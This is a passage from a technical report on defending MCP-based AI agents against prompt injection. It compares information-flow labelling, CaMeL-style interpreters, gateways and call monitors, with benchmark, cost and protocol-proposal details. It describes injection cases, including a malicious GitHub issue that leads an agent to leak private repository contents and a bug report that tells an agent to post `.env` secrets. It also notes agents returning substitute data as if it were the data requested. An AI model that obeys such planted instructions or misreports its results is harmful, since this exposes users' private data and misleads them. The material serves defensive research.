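The attacker could distort the summary but could not add code that reads a private repository. The interpreter would not even need information about which repositories are private.

### One label for the whole context

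The simplest design in Costa and colleagues' work keeps an ordinary agent loop and gives the conversation a single label. The label changes whenever a result arrives:

L(context) ← L(context) ⊔ L(result)

Every call the model then requests, along with all of its arguments, gets the context's label, because anything in the conversation may have influenced them. One policy allows consequential calls only from a trusted context. Another allows a call to send data only to people who have permission to read everything in the context.

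GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, has an experimental version of this design. It updates a context label after every tool result and attaches the label to each call. In the GitHub incident, reading the attacker's issue would label the context untrusted, and reading the private README would label it private. Microsoft, which worked with GitHub on the feature, describes a policy that stops an agent from posting publicly in such a context. The agent could still read the private file, but the attack would fail at step 4.

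The policy does not interrupt work that involves only public repositories or only private ones. This avoids many prompts, but a malicious issue could still make the agent post a misleading public comment if the agent had read nothing private. Copilot CLI also covers only some of the GitHub server's tools and no other MCP servers. After reading private data, a hijacked agent could therefore try to send it out through a tool that has no policy.

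FIDES, Costa and colleagues' full system, hides part of a tool result from the model if that part has a stricter label than the context. It stores the part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool, have a quarantined model extract something from the contents, or open the variable with a tool called `inspect`, which adds the variable's label to the context.

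Microsoft built this method into its Agent Framework and gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports. One report contains an instruction to read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, and post the contents as a comment. By default, the framework hides the report in a variable, and the main model doesn't see the instruction unless it opens the variable. The developer can instead let the main model read the report. If the model then follows the instruction, the framework lets it open `.env`, which makes the context private, but blocks the comment because `post_comment` accepts only public contexts.

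By default, the framework hides results only if they are untrusted, so a private file that the developer labels as trusted still enters the conversation and makes the whole context private. Costa and colleagues' experiments had the same limit because they created variables only for untrusted data.

Even when the context label is correct, someone who can see which tools an agent calls may learn something about the private data that influenced its choices. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would essentially require blocking every publicly visible call after the agent had read anything private.

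### A gateway that tracks the session

Ntousakis's system, SAMOS, moves the tracking into a gateway. The user lists the gateway in the client's configuration in place of the servers, so all MCP calls pass through it. The gateway uses Ntousakis's high and low labels for what each tool reads and writes. It also keeps one level for the session, which starts low unless the user chooses otherwise.

In the GitHub incident, `list_issues` reads a public repository and marks the session as low. When the agent tries to read a private repository at step 3, SAMOS blocks the attempt. The private text never reaches the model, so the model can't leak it through another tool.

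This rule is unusual because confidentiality rules normally let a session read private data and then restrict where it can write. SAMOS in effect treats public data as a sign that an outsider may be steering the agent, so its confidentiality label also serves as a trust label. This fails for a private mailbox, where strangers can write but only the owner can read. A malicious email would leave the session's level high, so the agent could still read other private data.

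`get_file_contents` reads both public and private repositories, so a single label doesn't fit it. If it were split into one tool for public repositories and one for private, the gateway could refuse a private read before it happens. If the tool instead reports each file's confidentiality, the gateway has to withhold a file that the server has already sent. `list_repositories` also needs care because the leak included a private repository's name. If the deployer gave that tool a high label, the gateway would stop the attack at step 2.

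A gateway also misses anything that doesn't go through MCP. If a coding agent opens a private file with a tool built into its client, the session's level stays the same. Because the current revision of MCP has no protocol-level sessions, the gateway needs another way to identify which calls belong to the same conversation. Ntousakis tested SAMOS only on the GitHub incident, so how often it blocks calls needlessly is unknown.

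Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that needs no labels. This would stop the attack at step 3, the first call that names a second repository, but it would also stop an agent from copying a typo fix between two public repositories.

### Matching arguments at the call boundary

*PACE* describes a monitor of the same name that examines each call just before it runs. It combines two checks.

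The tracking check compares the call's arguments with values that the agent has seen earlier. It also searches the arguments for protected values, such as passwords and personal data, in several forms:

- the original text, including changes of case or spacing;
- base64, base64url, hexadecimal and percent encoding;
- common hashes;
- prefixes of a fixed length.

The search misses paraphrases, translations, arithmetic encodings and short fragments. If a private README says "I am moving to South America", PACE can recognise the sentence in base64 but not "the author will soon leave the country". The search may also wrongly match harmless text that contains a short protected value by chance.

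The authority check compares the call's effects with what the user asked for. PACE derives the permitted operations, resources and arguments from the user's request alone, so a malicious document can't add to them.

The researchers tested PACE on eight benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B. They compared it with published defences, which they ran themselves, in 79 combinations of model and attack type. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 combinations, tied for lowest in 14 and had a higher rate than at least one other defence in three. On the full benchmarks, it reduced task completion by at most three percentage points. Its weakest result in the main comparison was on the enhanced attacks in InjecAgent, where 30.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna.

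The table gives the range across the three models on three of the benchmarks. Attack success is for the most effective type of attack.

| Benchmark | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 48.0–100% | 62.6–75.7% |
| AgentDojo | CaMeL | 0.3–36.1% | 35.1–60.0% |
| AgentDojo | PACE | 0–8.1% | 59.7–75.3% |
| AgentDyn | None | 19.5–32.5% | 63.4–74.8% |
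| AgentDyn | CaMeL | 0–5.5% | 0–3.8% |
| AgentDyn | PACE | 0–0.1% | 60.5–73.6% |
| WASP (web tasks) | None | 4.8–19.1% | 78.6–86.9% |
| WASP (web tasks) | FIDES | 23.8–40.5% | 0–59.5% |
| WASP (web tasks) | PACE | 0–7.1% | 91.7–95.2% |

The figures for CaMeL and FIDES may be unreliable. CaMeL's published AgentDojo results show almost no successful attacks. On WASP, attacks succeeded more often with FIDES than with no defence, which suggests that the researchers' adaptation of FIDES to the benchmark did not work as intended. The comparison with an unprotected agent is more reliable.

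A further experiment switched parts of PACE on and off in 1,167 cases with Qwen. On the AgentDojo cases, the tracking check alone reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero, but it also cut task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%. The authority check alone also stopped the attacks, and left completion at 64.6%. On PASB, a benchmark for personal agents, 31.0% of attacks succeeded with the tracking check alone and none with the authority check alone. PACE's good results therefore come mainly from comparing calls with the user's request, and are little evidence that matching values works.

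The tested version also differs from the one the researchers' proofs fully cover. It can let a call through if the tracking check blocks it but the authority check accepts it. It can also alter a call and send it without checking the altered version. An automated search for new attacks on 30 AgentDojo cases succeeded 21 times against the unprotected agent and never against PACE, but all 30 attacks had goals outside the user's request.

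The benchmarks don't include the GitHub incident, but the likely outcome can be inferred from PACE's rules. The tested version lets low-impact calls through, so the agent could probably read the private README. The user asked only to look at the issues, so PACE should block the pull request. In Ntousakis's version of the incident, the user asks the agent to "address" the issues, which could include opening a pull request. The outcome might then depend on whether PACE detected the private text.

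Fan and colleagues' PACT also checks arguments at the call boundary, but its guarantee doesn't cover the model's choice of tool. If the user asks about a repository and a malicious issue makes the model delete that repository, the call passes the check because the repository's name came from the user. In an interpreter, the issue could not add the deletion to the program.

### Where each design stops the incident

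| Design | Where the attack stops | What the design must know |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL-style interpreter | Before step 2, because the program contains no such call | That the tool descriptions are safe for the planner to read |
| Copilot CLI's context label | Step 4, the public write | Which repositories are private, and which calls publish data |
| Agent Framework with hidden variables | Before step 2, if the model leaves the issue hidden; otherwise step 4 | Labels for each result, and what context each tool accepts |
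| SAMOS | Step 3, the private read | Which repositories are private, before the client receives a file |
| PACE, as tested | Step 4, if the request doesn't cover the write | What the request permits, and what each call does |

Stopping the private read is safer if some outgoing tools have no policy. If only the public write is stopped, the user can still work with private data after reading a public issue, but every route by which data can leave needs a check. Microsoft counts links in the agent's displayed answer as such a route, since a link to an outside host can carry data in its URL.

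### A harmless task with public and private data

Suppose Alex asks an agent to show him issue 12 from the public `docs` repository and a release checklist from a private one, then reply "Fixed in version 2.4" to the issue. An interpreter could run this program:

```
issue = get_issue("docs", 12)
checklist = get_file("releases", "checklist.md")
print(issue.body, checklist.text)
post_comment("docs", 12, "Fixed in version 2.4")
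```

The comment comes from Alex's request and contains nothing from the issue or the checklist. The interpreter labels it trusted and public, then posts it.

With a context label like Copilot CLI's, the policy blocks the agent's comment because the agent has already read both untrusted and private text. Agent Framework hides the issue, but a trusted checklist still makes the context private, so `post_comment` rejects the call. SAMOS stops the agent before it tries to comment, by blocking the checklist after the agent has read the public issue.

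PACE should allow the comment because Alex specified the text and the destination. But if the private checklist contains the same phrase, the tracking check may misclassify the comment as leaked data. The tested version could still post the comment if the authority check accepted the call.

Alex can avoid some of these blocks by changing the order. A context label won't block the comment if the agent posts it before opening the checklist. He can also use a separate session for the private part. Microsoft suggests making agents aware of labels and policies so they can plan around blocks themselves.

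Costa and colleagues measured the cost of coarse labels on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows how many tasks each design completed when there was no attack:

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context label, policies off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Context label, policies on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policies on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

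With policies on, both designs stopped every genuine attack in the test, so the coarse label reduced usefulness but not security. In one Slack task, FIDES fetched a list of channels it didn't need, and the list made its context less trusted. The travel tasks were the exception because their policies let many tools run in an untrusted context. FIDES did worse there mainly because GPT-4o struggled to use variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

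Checks can block legitimate work even when labels are precise. Girrens and Wang's SPA tracks each value separately, yet its checks reduced completion of the standard AgentDojo tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. An interpreter avoids blocks caused by unrelated data in the same conversation, but a call can still be blocked because of data it uses.

### Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads

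The interpreter, too, has a weakness when a task depends on data the planner hasn't seen. If Alex asks an agent to fix the open issues in a repository, the planner can't know which files to open or what to change until something has read the issues. A program can include branches for situations the planner foresees, but an issue might require almost anything.

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests miss this problem because only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it works. Their benchmark has 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life, with an average of 7.1 steps. All require replanning and contain a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness. In PACE's tests on the same benchmark,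 CaMeL completed almost none of the tasks. Because every task was chosen to require replanning, these results don't show how an interpreter would do on a typical day's work.

The share of affected tasks also depends on how "data-dependent" is defined. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of calls and final answer would work for every possible content of the data. By that definition, more than 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent. But some data-dependent tasks need only a simple branch, which an interpreter can run, such as creating a calendar event only if an email contains a meeting request.

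Moving the labels into the agent loop lets the model read and replan, but the policy may still block its next action. Once the model has read the checkout page, its context is untrusted, so a strict policy will block any purchase. FIDES offers a compromise based on its narrow types. The quarantined model answers yes or no, or picks from a fixed list of tasks, and the main model plans its next step from that answer alone. Every task on the list must be tolerable even if an attacker chooses it.

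PACE completed 60.5–73.6% of the AgentDyn tasks because its model could read everything and change its plan, while the user's request limited the actions it could take. In the smaller experiment with Qwen, however, PACE reduced completion on AgentDyn cases from 66.7% to 33.3%. Deriving permissions from the request gives less protection when the request is broad. For example, "Fix the open issues" could authorise changes to many files, and an attacker's change might look like one of them.

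An interpreter gives stronger protection with fewer needless blocks when a task is routine and its steps are known. For open-ended work, developers can use an agent loop with a context label, but a person will have to approve some calls.

### What developers can use

None of the tracking designs compared here is a finished product yet.

| Design | Status |
|---|---|
| Labels from GitHub's MCP server | Available as an option; another program has to enforce them |
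| Context label in Copilot CLI | Experimental, behind the `FIDES_IFC` flag |
| Labels and hidden variables in Agent Framework | Included in the Python package from version 1.3.0, but marked experimental |
| Microsoft's labelling gateway | Open source, for experiments |
| Dromedary, the CaMeL-style interpreter for MCP | Experimental; Microsoft warns against production use |
| SAMOS | Master's thesis with one case study |
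| PACE | Research paper with accompanying code |

pkg.go.dev confirms that GitHub's package only defines labels and that the enforcement engine is a separate service. Microsoft's documentation says that a .NET version of the Agent Framework feature is coming soon. It also lists two unsolved problems: one untrusted issue makes the rest of a run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it from the context, and approval prompts give the user little detail about the labels behind a block.

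## How much cost and delay does tracking add?

Most of the overhead of a capability-tracking interpreter comes from extra calls to language models and from waiting for people. Label operations add very little overhead, because a computer can unite two lists of sources or intersect two reader sets in far less time than a model needs to write a word.

| Source of overhead | How often it occurs | What makes it larger |
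|---|---|---|
| Writing the program | Once per request | Many tool definitions and return types |
| Rewriting it after errors | After each failed attempt | A weak planner, or missing output schemas |
| Quarantined-model calls | Once per extraction | Free text, especially inside a loop |
| Label operations | Every step | Very large reader sets |
| Policy checks that query a server | Before some calls | Slow servers and large groups |
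| Waiting for approval | When a policy refers a call | Strict or missing labels |

CaMeL was much slower than prompt-based defences in *ToolFence*'s tests, partly because its programs are usually longer than an ordinary tool call. CaMeL's policies run without a model, but a policy like Microsoft's for Teams channels adds a request to the chat server before each post.

### Tokens, time and completed tasks

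*AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a different defence, includes measurements of CaMeL on AgentDojo. The times and token counts below are averages per task under an injection attack, and the completion rates are for tasks without an attack.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL | Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | Llama 3.3 70B, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11.5 s | 165.5 s | 14.2 s | 105.4 s |
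| Input tokens | 11,924 | 126,572 | 22,770 | 89,720 |
| Output tokens | 811 | 22,727 | 467 | 3,242 |
| Tasks completed | 57.6% | 38.0% | 59.8% | 37.0% |

*PowerLens* (2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, at $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, CaMeL raised the cost of a task from about 0.6 cents to 9.5 cents. CaMeL used 22,727 output tokens per task, too many for a single program, so repeated attempts probably caused much of the increase.

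In an older measurement, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a much smaller overhead. On the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent. The test used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and did not count tool documentation. The median also doesn't reflect the few tasks that need many repairs. Researchers have since tested CaMeL on newer models and reported averages, which include those tasks.

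Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. Each model served as both planner and quarantined model, and had up to ten attempts to repair a failed program. Four of the models show how much the results vary:

| Model | Tokens per task, no defence | Tokens per task, CaMeL | Completed, no defence | Completed, CaMeL |
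|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 19,400 | 36,100 | 81.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 28,400 | 52,800 | 90.7% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49,100 | 211,600 | 20.6% | 11.3% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 33,800 | 31,500 | 75.3% | 9.3% |
| Average of all 15 | 28,000 | 93,700 | 59.4% | 24.9% |

Granite used fewer tokens with CaMeL only because it usually failed to write any code, leaving no runnable program in 68% of its runs. On one Slack task, Qwen3 1.7B made 30 model calls without running any tools.

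CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, an industrial benchmark in which one agent delegates work to four others. When every agent ran CaMeL, completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers turned off all policies, so blocked calls didn't contribute to the drop. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In some, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one, which the program then used as if it were the data requested.

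Designs that keep the ordinary agent loop avoid the extra work of writing programs. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests one for browser agents. Website operators label parts of their pages, and the client hides untrusted or private text in variables. On 56 tasks with five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the estimated cost per task was $0.37–1.42 with SPIDES and $0.17–0.66 without a defence. SPIDES completed 67–86% of the tasks, and the unprotected agent completed 58–91%. SPIDES did slightly better with one Claude model and clearly better with another, partly because hiding text avoided some refusals by the provider's safety filters.

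### Twenty emails and one reply

Suppose a print shop has emailed Alex a delivery date. Alex asks an agent to find the message among his twenty newest emails and reply to orders@printshop.example that the date is fine. There are three ways to do it:

- With **ordinary tool calling**, the model requests the emails, reads all twenty and sends the reply, then reads the conversation again to tell Alex that it has finished.
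- A program with **twenty extraction calls** sends each email to the quarantined model and asks whether it proposes a delivery date.
- A program with **one extraction call** uses the `sender` field to find the right email and asks the quarantined model only for its date.

The last program might look like this:

```
emails = search_emails(limit=20)
matches = [e for e in emails if e.sender == "orders@printshop.example"]
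day = query_ai_assistant("Find the delivery date: " + matches[0].body, datetime)
send_email(recipients=["orders@printshop.example"],
           subject="Delivery", body="This date is fine: " + str(day))
```

The calculation uses PowerLens's prices for Gemini 2.5 Flash and these assumed token counts:

- An email has 500 tokens.
- The ordinary agent's instructions and tool definitions have 3,000 tokens, and it writes 100 tokens in each of three turns.
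- The planner's prompt has 6,000 tokens, because it also has to explain the restricted language and what each tool returns. The program has 800 tokens and works the first time.
- An extraction call reads 200 tokens of instructions plus the email, and writes 50 tokens.

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calling | 29,000 | 300 | $9.45 |
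| Twenty extraction calls | 20,000 | 1,800 | $10.50 |
| One extraction call | 6,700 | 850 | $4.14 |

The number of extraction calls accounts for the whole difference between the two programs. The comparison with ordinary tool calling depends on other assumptions, which the next table varies one at a time.

| Changed assumption | Ordinary tool calling | Twenty extraction calls | One extraction call |
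|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.45 | $10.50 | $4.14 |
| Emails have 2,000 tokens | $27.45 | $19.50 | $4.59 |
| The provider charges a tenth of the price for repeated input | $5.13 | $10.50 | $4.14 |
| The program needs two repairs | $9.45 | $18.10 | $11.74 |

If each repair costs as much as the first attempt, it adds $3.80 per 1,000 requests. The program with one extraction call is then still cheaper than ordinary tool calling after one repair, but not after two. For the program with twenty calls, the comparison depends on how long the emails are and how much it costs for the ordinary agent to reread them. Many providers discount repeated input, which lowers the ordinary agent's cost because it sends the same emails twice.

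The program with one extraction call may also need an approval, because under strict tracking a search through the `sender` fields combines the labels of all twenty emails. The program with twenty extraction calls has the same problem. Alex's planner can avoid it by passing the print shop's address to the mail server's own search, if the server supports that and the company labels each result separately.

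### Parallel calls, smaller models and structured results

The twenty extraction calls don't depend on each other, so the interpreter can run them in parallel. Suppose the planner takes 10 seconds to write a program, each extraction takes 1 second and each turn of an ordinary agent takes 3 seconds. Ignoring the time the tools themselves take, the ordinary agent needs 9 seconds. The program needs 30 seconds if it makes the extraction calls in sequence, or 11 if it makes them in parallel. Parallel calls save time but not tokens, and they can waste tokens if the first email already has the answer. They may also exceed the provider's rate limits.

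Reads from different tools can also run in parallel if none of them changes anything. Running writes in parallel is riskier because one may succeed while another fails. An interpreter could also look up a channel's members while the planner is still working, but the list might be out of date by the time the program posts to the channel.

Putting all twenty emails in one extraction call would also save tokens. Under the same assumptions, this would cost $6.99 per 1,000 requests. However, the answer would carry the emails' combined label, and any one of them could make the answer false.

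A smaller quarantined model would make each extraction cheaper. It might make more mistakes, but its answers would still be untrusted and it would still have no tools. A smaller planner is a worse choice because it might write a program that won't run, which wastes everything spent on it. Xu and colleagues, Peters-Gill and colleagues and Zverev and colleagues all used the same model for both roles, so their results don't show how much using different models would save.

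Structured results can remove extraction calls, as the `sender` field does here, but the client then depends on the server to fill in the fields correctly. Planners don't always use structured results. In one program that Peters-Gill and colleagues print, Fable 5 already had a machine's sensor names from a file. It still called the quarantined model to write them out as an answer, though the program could have returned the list directly.

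Limiting a quarantined model to narrow answer types can increase the number of calls to it. Zverev and colleagues compared SPIDES with UCM, whose quarantined model may return numbers or choices from a list but no free text. UCM averaged 8.3 to 33.8 quarantined-model calls per task, depending on the main model, while SPIDES averaged 1.3 to 2.8. UCM shows its narrow answers directly to the main model, and attackers who falsified data still succeeded in 43–63% of trials. SPIDES keeps free-form answers in labelled variables and stopped those attacks.

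Replacing the program with a simpler plan saves even more. CapLite's planner lists the planned writes, and fixed code allows a write only if the user's request includes every important value, such as the recipient or the amount. CapLite used 17,100 tokens per AgentDojo task, less than a fifth of CaMeL's average and fewer than the unprotected agent used. When not under attack, it completed 28.1% of tasks, slightly more than CaMeL, and no attack succeeded in 13,935 trials. But its plans can't loop over records or branch on their contents, and CaMeL did better with the two larger Gemma models, which could write programs with loops and branches.

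### When a code interface saves more than tracking costs

Code interfaces save the most when an agent has many tools or moves large results between them. In the email example, the ordinary agent sends the tool definitions three times, while the planner sends them once. If those definitions took 50,000 tokens instead of 3,000, and repeated input were not discounted, 1,000 requests would cost $51.75 with ordinary tool calling and $24.60 with a program that makes twenty extraction calls. A planner could reduce its cost by opening only the definitions it needs, as in Anthropic's design.

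Large results have a similar effect. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary agent would have to write out a 50,000-token transcript, which would cost 12.5 cents at $2.50 per million tokens. A program avoids that cost. If the task also needs a summary, the quarantined model has to read the transcript but not reproduce it.

The savings are small when an agent has few tools and short results, or when most of the work is reading free text. A code interface without labels offers the same savings, so tracking would only add cost for a company that already uses one. Part of that cost comes from describing each tool's results. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add full return schemas to every tool's description before CaMeL's planner could write useful programs.

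### Failed tasks and approval requests

Average tokens per task understates how many tokens a system that often fails uses for each task it completes. In Xu and colleagues' tests under attack, CaMeL completed 27.2% of tasks and the unprotected agent 50.2%. CaMeL used about 344,000 tokens per completed task and the unprotected agent about 56,000, a ratio of six rather than the three found by averaging over all tasks. With Gemma 4 12B, which usually wrote working programs, the ratio was only about two.

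A person's time can cost far more than tokens. If Alex's time is worth $60 an hour and a failed reply takes him five minutes to finish by hand, that failure costs $5, enough to pay for about 480 requests that each use twenty extraction calls. An approval that takes him 20 seconds costs as much as about 30 such requests. If Alex is away from his desk when an approval is needed, the program waits until he returns.

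The overhead of a failed run also depends on when it stops. Girrens and Wang's SPA checks a whole plan before running any tool. With GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo, label checks stopped about 53% of runs at this point, when each had used one planner call and changed nothing. CaMeL, by contrast, can stop a program partway through. To reduce rejections, Girrens and Wang suggest giving fields separate labels and arguments separate trust requirements.

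Some blocked tasks can be completed if the system asks a person for approval. SPIDES made an average of 1.84 approval requests per completed task. If each request took 20 seconds to answer, Alex would spend about 37 seconds on approvals for a task he had delegated. SOPGuard, which asks only when data moves between websites, made 0.22 requests per completed task but let more than half of the attacks through. When Zverev and colleagues required the same protection from every design and allowed at most eight approvals, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM with each model.

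These figures assume an ideal user who approves every harmless request and refuses every harmful one. Kravchenko and colleagues warn that mandatory approvals cause fatigue, and a tired user who approves everything removes the protection. Better planning can reduce the number of requests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes PRUDENTIA, a planner that usually completed more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES or a basic planner when only a few approvals were allowed. CapLite's main tests allow no approvals and count each request for one as a failure. In runs without an attack, these requests accounted for 8–12% of failed tasks. Most of the other failures came from bad plans or wrong answers, which approval would not have fixed.

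The way a client presents a request also affects how long people take to decide on it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports a test in which people who saw an action's likely consequences decided faster than people who saw a log with the same evidence. The first group also approved fewer unsafe actions, but the sample was too small to be sure of that difference.

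## Could the protocol itself carry labels and policies?

If MCP had standard fields for labels and policies, a server's author could describe each tool once, and every company that uses the tool could share that description. The behaviour hints were a first step, and maintainers' doubts about them also apply to most later proposals.

### Why the behaviour hints are only hints

The protocol's 26 March 2025 revision added the four hints. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a display title. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint, requiring clients to distrust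 hints by default, and letting each client decide how much weight to give a hint.

The damage from a false annotation depends on how the client uses it. A false title makes the client display a misleading name, while a false `readOnlyHint` can make it skip the confirmation that would have stopped a deletion.

The same post distinguishes hints, which inform decisions and are still useful if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which software enforces. If an annotation is useful only if it is true, the post recommends putting the guarantee somewhere else, such as the authorization layer or the runtime. For example, to be sure that a tool can't send data out, a company should block the tool's network access.

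Labels fit the distinction between hints and contracts badly, because an interpreter that accepts a server's label treats a hint as a contract. If the server labels a private file "public", the interpreter will let the file out every time.

Clients have made little use of the existing hints. In March 2026, no MCP client showed annotations in approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. Most clients trusted any server the user had chosen to install.

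### Trust and sensitivity annotations

Changes to MCP go through Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. The one closest to an interpreter's needs is SEP-1913, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. The existing hints describe what a tool does, whereas SEP-1913 would describe the data that passes through it. The blogger gyorgy, in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, lists its main new fields:

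- `sensitiveHint`, which is low, medium or high;
- `privateHint`;
- `maliciousActivityHint`;
- `attribution`, for where the data came from.

Morrow, who posts on GitHub as SamMorrowDrums, wrote a companion proposal, *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), in which servers would attach these annotations to results and clients would pass them on with later requests. A server could also annotate each search result in a list separately.

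The proposal includes rules for combining annotations, which Model Context Protocol (2026) summarises. Within a session, sensitivity can rise but never fall, a yes-or-no hint stays true once any result has set it, and attributions accumulate. If s is the sensitivity, p the private flag and A the set of attributions, the rule is:

(s₁, p₁, A₁) ⊔ (s₂, p₂, A₂) = (max(s₁, s₂), p₁ ∨ p₂, A₁ ∪ A₂)

This resembles CaMeL's rule, but with attributions in place of sources, and a level and a flag in place of the reader set. Like any coarse level, the annotation therefore couldn't show that Marco isn't allowed to read Priya's sales figures.

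Applied to a whole session, the rule produces a context label. An interpreter could apply the same rule to each value instead.

In April 2026, kapil8811 submitted a Python library for SEP-1913 in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. It includes a policy engine, code for combining annotations, and a sample medical-clinic server with eight annotated tools. The library also covers categories of data, such as financial records and credentials, and the destinations of a tool's inputs and outputs. Morrow's original summary did not include these fields, so the design was apparently still growing.

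### Hints for secrets, unsafe output and outgoing data

Three smaller proposals would each add one hint: `secretHint` (SEP-1560), `unsafeOutputHint` (SEP-1561) and `trustedHint` (SEP-1487). Judging by their names, the first two would warn a client about what a tool returns. Such a warning is little use to a cautious interpreter, which already gives unlabelled results the strictest label. An assurance that a tool's output is safe would be more useful, but the interpreter can't accept one from a server it doesn't trust, because a hostile server would also set `trustedHint`.

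Model Context Protocol also describes an `egressHint` for tools that can send data out, for example by emailing or uploading it. At present `openWorldHint` covers both reading outside text and sending data out, although reading calls for an untrusted label on the result and sending calls for a policy on the arguments. Separate hints would let an interpreter apply better default policies, but they still wouldn't specify which argument names the recipient.

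SEP-1984 is a broader set of annotations meant for governance and user interfaces. When the maintainer Jonathan Hefner read an early draft, it wasn't clear to him how a client would behave differently if it received them. Interpreters would behave differently for some annotations, because changing a label changes which calls they allow.

### Annotations for particular arguments

SEP-1862 addresses tools whose risk depends on how the client uses them. A `manage_files` tool that can both read and delete has to declare itself destructive, so clients ask for confirmation even when it only reads. Under the proposal, the client would first send a `tools/resolve` request with the arguments it intends to use:

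```
{ "method": "tools/resolve",
  "params": { "name": "manage_files", "arguments": { "action": "read" } } }
```

The server would reply with a tool definition whose annotations fit that call, in this case read-only and not destructive. Clients that skip this step would still have the original annotations, which describe the worst case.

Morrow's first version returned only the annotations. After a reviewer pointed to a similar mechanism in the protocol code editors use to communicate with language tools, Morrow changed it to return the whole definition. The same request could later report a call's cost or the permissions it needs. Connor Peet of Microsoft asked what a client should do if the new definition has a different input schema, which might reject the arguments the client just sent.

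For an interpreter, a bigger problem is that the client sends the arguments to the server to find out how risky the call is. If one argument is a confidential email, the server receives it before any policy has approved the call. The interpreter should therefore apply its policy to the `tools/resolve` request too, or send only the arguments that affect the risk, such as the action or the repository name. The server's answer can also go out of date if, for example, someone makes a public repository private before the real call.

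### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals had become part of MCP by the start of December 2026.

| Proposal | Status in March 2026 | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913, trust and sensitivity | Draft | Draft in July; not accepted by late November |
| SEP-1984, governance and interfaces | Draft | Draft in July; not accepted by late November |
| SEP-1862, annotations for particular arguments | Draft | Draft in July; not accepted by late November |
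| SEP-1487, SEP-1560 and SEP-1561, single hints | Proposal, without a sponsor | Not accepted by late November; probably dormant |

The July statuses come from Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*. Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* explains that a "draft" proposal has a sponsor and is under informal review. The late-November index on Model Context Protocol's site lists none of the six as accepted or final. The three single hints have probably lapsed, because Model Context Protocol closes any proposal that has no sponsor after 180 days, but an author can revive a closed proposal by finding a sponsor.

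The next revision of the Model Context Protocol is due on 30 March 2027 and is unlikely to include labels. Proposals for it have to be final by mid-January. The protocol's roadmap, last updated on 16 November, doesn't include trust labels in any of its five priority areas. Proposals outside those areas wait longer and need a stronger justification. Older ones also need a working group or the core maintainers to sponsor them before their next formal review. The Tool Annotations Interest Group, which Morrow and Reichel lead, can only make recommendations. After March, the next regular release is in September 2027.

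Two other items on the roadmap could affect labels. Maintainers plan to redesign how tools return results, and any standard label for results would have to fit the new design. They may also deprecate content annotations because few developers use them. One of these annotations is `audience`, the closest thing MCP has to a reader set.

### One call in Microsoft's format

Microsoft has built a format that works without any change to the protocol. It puts labels in the `_meta` field of calls and results, and policies in the `_meta` field of tool definitions.

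Suppose Alex asks an agent to summarise Priya's latest message about the launch and post the summary in a channel. The channel's only members are Alex and Priya, whose directory numbers are 7001 and 7002. Their company runs Microsoft's labelling gateway in front of its chat server and has adapted Microsoft's channel policy to use these numbers.

1. **Listing the tools.** The client sends `tools/list`. The gateway returns the definition of `SendMessageToChannel` with a policy attached, either as the full text of a Rego program or as a reference to a well-known policy.
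2. **Labelling the call.** The client prepares the call and attaches labels to it:

```
{ "name": "SendMessageToChannel",
  "arguments": { "channelId": "launch",
                 "content": "The launch is now on Friday." },
  "_meta": { "com.github.ifc/labels": {
    "$": { "integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": "public" },
    "$.arguments.content": {
      "integrity": "untrusted",
      "confidentiality": ["7001", "7002"] } } } }
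```

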